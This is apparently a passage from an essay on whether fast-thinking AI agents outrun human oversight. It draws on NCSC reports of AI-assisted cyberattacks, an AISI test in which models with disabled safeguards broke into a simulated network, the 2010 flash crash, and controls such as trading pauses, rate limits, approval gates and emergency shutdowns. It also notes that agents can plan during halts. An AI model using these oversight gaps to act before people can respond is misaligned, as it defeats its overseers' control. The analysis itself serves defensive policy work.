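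People who use AI to do harm already have harmful goals. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to leave hostile groups' goals largely unchanged. According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is highly likely to help these groups operate faster, more efficiently and at a larger scale.

Fast systems can also do damage by accident. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software incorrectly, and its computers began sending huge numbers of unwanted orders. The staff took about 45 minutes to stop them, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The software was not intelligent, and a slower program with the same fault would have lost less before someone found it.

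### AI-assisted cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are a good test of the argument because they happen almost entirely in software. On November 24, 2026, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that many of the attackers used software that directs AI agents to look for weaknesses. Developers originally made this software for authorised tests of an organisation's defences. The NCSC found that these systems worked faster than human attackers working without them, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from failures and cost little to run. Attackers could now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

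But the NCSC found that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also noisy, and so fairly easy to detect, although future tools may be stealthier. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, a trade association's summary of the NCSC's annual review, makes the same point about the review's incident data, noting that none of the AI use the NCSC observed in real attacks had made a new class of attack possible.

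The attacks have still become a serious problem. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on November 30 that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. One of them hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026) reports that Burnham inferred the use of AI from the speed and nature of the activity. The department followed a plan it had rehearsed and temporarily took some online services down as a precaution. Payments continued, and investigators had found no evidence that the attackers took personal data. People noticed the attack and responded in time to avoid the worst outcomes.

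These events support a limited form of the second premise. AI agents can find and use a weakness before a careless organisation fixes it. The reports don't show how much of this comes from serial speed, because the agents also work in large numbers, cost little and never need a break.

People also made some of the decisions in a well-known earlier case. ISACA's *AI Driven Ransomware Fuels Rise in New Cyberthreat Groups* describes a Chinese-backed group that used Claude to carry out 80% to 90% of each operation. Human operators stepped in at four to six key points in each break-in. If each decision took half an hour, they would add two or three hours to an attack, however fast the model was.

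Better models may matter more than faster ones against well-defended targets. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, built a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6 Astra and the standard version of GPT-5.6 Sol write at about the same pace, so faster writing doesn't explain Astra's success. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team.

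### Defenders have fast models too

Only one side is fast in Critch's film, but a company under attack can use a fast AI too. When an alert comes in at OpenAI, its engineers use the fast version of Sol to read logs, decide what to check next, and help prepare or test a fix. The engineers remain responsible for judgement and deploying the fix. Britain's government also uses AI to search its own code, and a pilot project found hundreds of possible flaws, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*.

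Attackers may still gain more at first. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, sees the main obstacle for defenders as organisational rather than technical. An attacker doesn't care if an agent breaks something, but a hospital needs meetings and tests to be sure that an automatic defence won't cut off its own doctors. Chismon suggests starting with the least risky actions, which often means having the AI advise a person instead of changing a system directly.

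Suppose an attack takes two hours of an agent's thinking, and a repair also takes two hours, one for an agent's thinking and one for people to check and install it. If the agents on both sides think 14 times faster, the attack takes about 9 minutes and the repair takes about 64. The defenders would do better to find the flaw first, because the length of a repair doesn't matter if it is finished before the attack begins.

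### The flash crash

People who work in financial markets have more experience than almost anyone with machines that act too fast for humans to follow. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell to about 9% below the previous day's close, mostly within minutes, then quickly recovered much of the loss.

The two US market regulators investigated the 2010 flash crash and described how it developed. An investment fund company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, tied to the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The program set its selling rate at 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading firms bought some of the contracts and began trading them rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts but together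 bought only about 200 more than they sold.

The contracts had lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes when the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused trading in them for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, more buyers appeared, and the price began to recover after trading resumed. Individual shares kept falling for a little longer. Some sold for a cent, and exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades. The causes remain disputed, and a London trader later pleaded guilty to manipulating the market that day with orders he meant to cancel.

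Five seconds is hardly long enough for a person to understand what is happening, and no one could have been relied on to trigger the pause in time. It worked because the exchange had programmed it in advance. After the crash, regulators introduced longer pauses for individual shares. The first version of the rule stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes.

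Pauses can also cause problems. On August 24, 2015, US exchanges imposed nearly 1,300 trading pauses. Many of these were for funds that hold a collection of shares, and traders struggled to work out what a fund was worth when some of the shares it held weren't trading.

A pause also stops an agent from acting but not from thinking. During a five-minute trading halt, an agent with a k of 1,000 gets about three and a half subjective days to plan its next move. The halt helps people if they learn something during it or use it to shut off the agent's access. If they do neither, the agent may be better prepared than they are when trading resumes.

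A limit on how often anyone can act doesn't have this weakness. If a lock with a four-digit code accepts ten guesses an hour, trying every code takes about six weeks, however fast the guesser thinks. The NCSC recommends similar limits on requests to computer systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. The NCSC also suggests restricting how quickly people can create new accounts and planting false targets, which waste an agent's time and reveal its presence.

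An exchange can impose a delay on everyone because every trade passes through its computers, but no single system handles everything an AI might do. Banks, cloud providers and email services could each slow down suspicious activity on their own systems, though a service that makes every customer wait may lose business to one that doesn't.

### Decisions matter more than thoughts

Barnett's argument that the rate of good decisions matters more than thinking speed came from a dispute about war. His opponent expected AI to make events happen faster. Barnett replied that economic growth and decision-making had already accelerated greatly over the centuries, and wars hadn't become much more frequent. His opponent considered this very weak evidence, because wars are rare and their frequency is hard to measure. He also said that meetings seem to take about as long as they ever did, and that income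 per person had grown perhaps 10 to 30 times, while thinking might speed up a thousandfold.

The distinction is useful even if the history is weak evidence. Suppose an agent with a k of 100 thinks for one subjective hour before each important decision. It makes 100 such decisions an hour, so a person who checks once an hour will be far behind. If it instead thinks for 100 subjective hours before each decision, it makes one an hour. Those decisions may be much better, but a person has as much time to respond to each as they would with a human colleague.

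Counting decisions can also understate the danger, because one irreversible decision may do more harm than a million small ones. An agent that spends a subjective century planning a single action might look inactive until it acts. Responding quickly afterwards would help little, so people would need some control over the action beforehand.

Nobody can approve every small step a fast agent takes, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* warns that problems can be harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review their actions. Overseers can instead require a person's approval for the few actions that would be hard to undo. The NCSC also advises organisations to limit what agents can access and to keep an emergency shutdown, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. If a person must trigger the shutdown, its speed depends on whether anyone is watching.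 An automatic shutdown can act within milliseconds, but its designers must decide beforehand what should trigger it.
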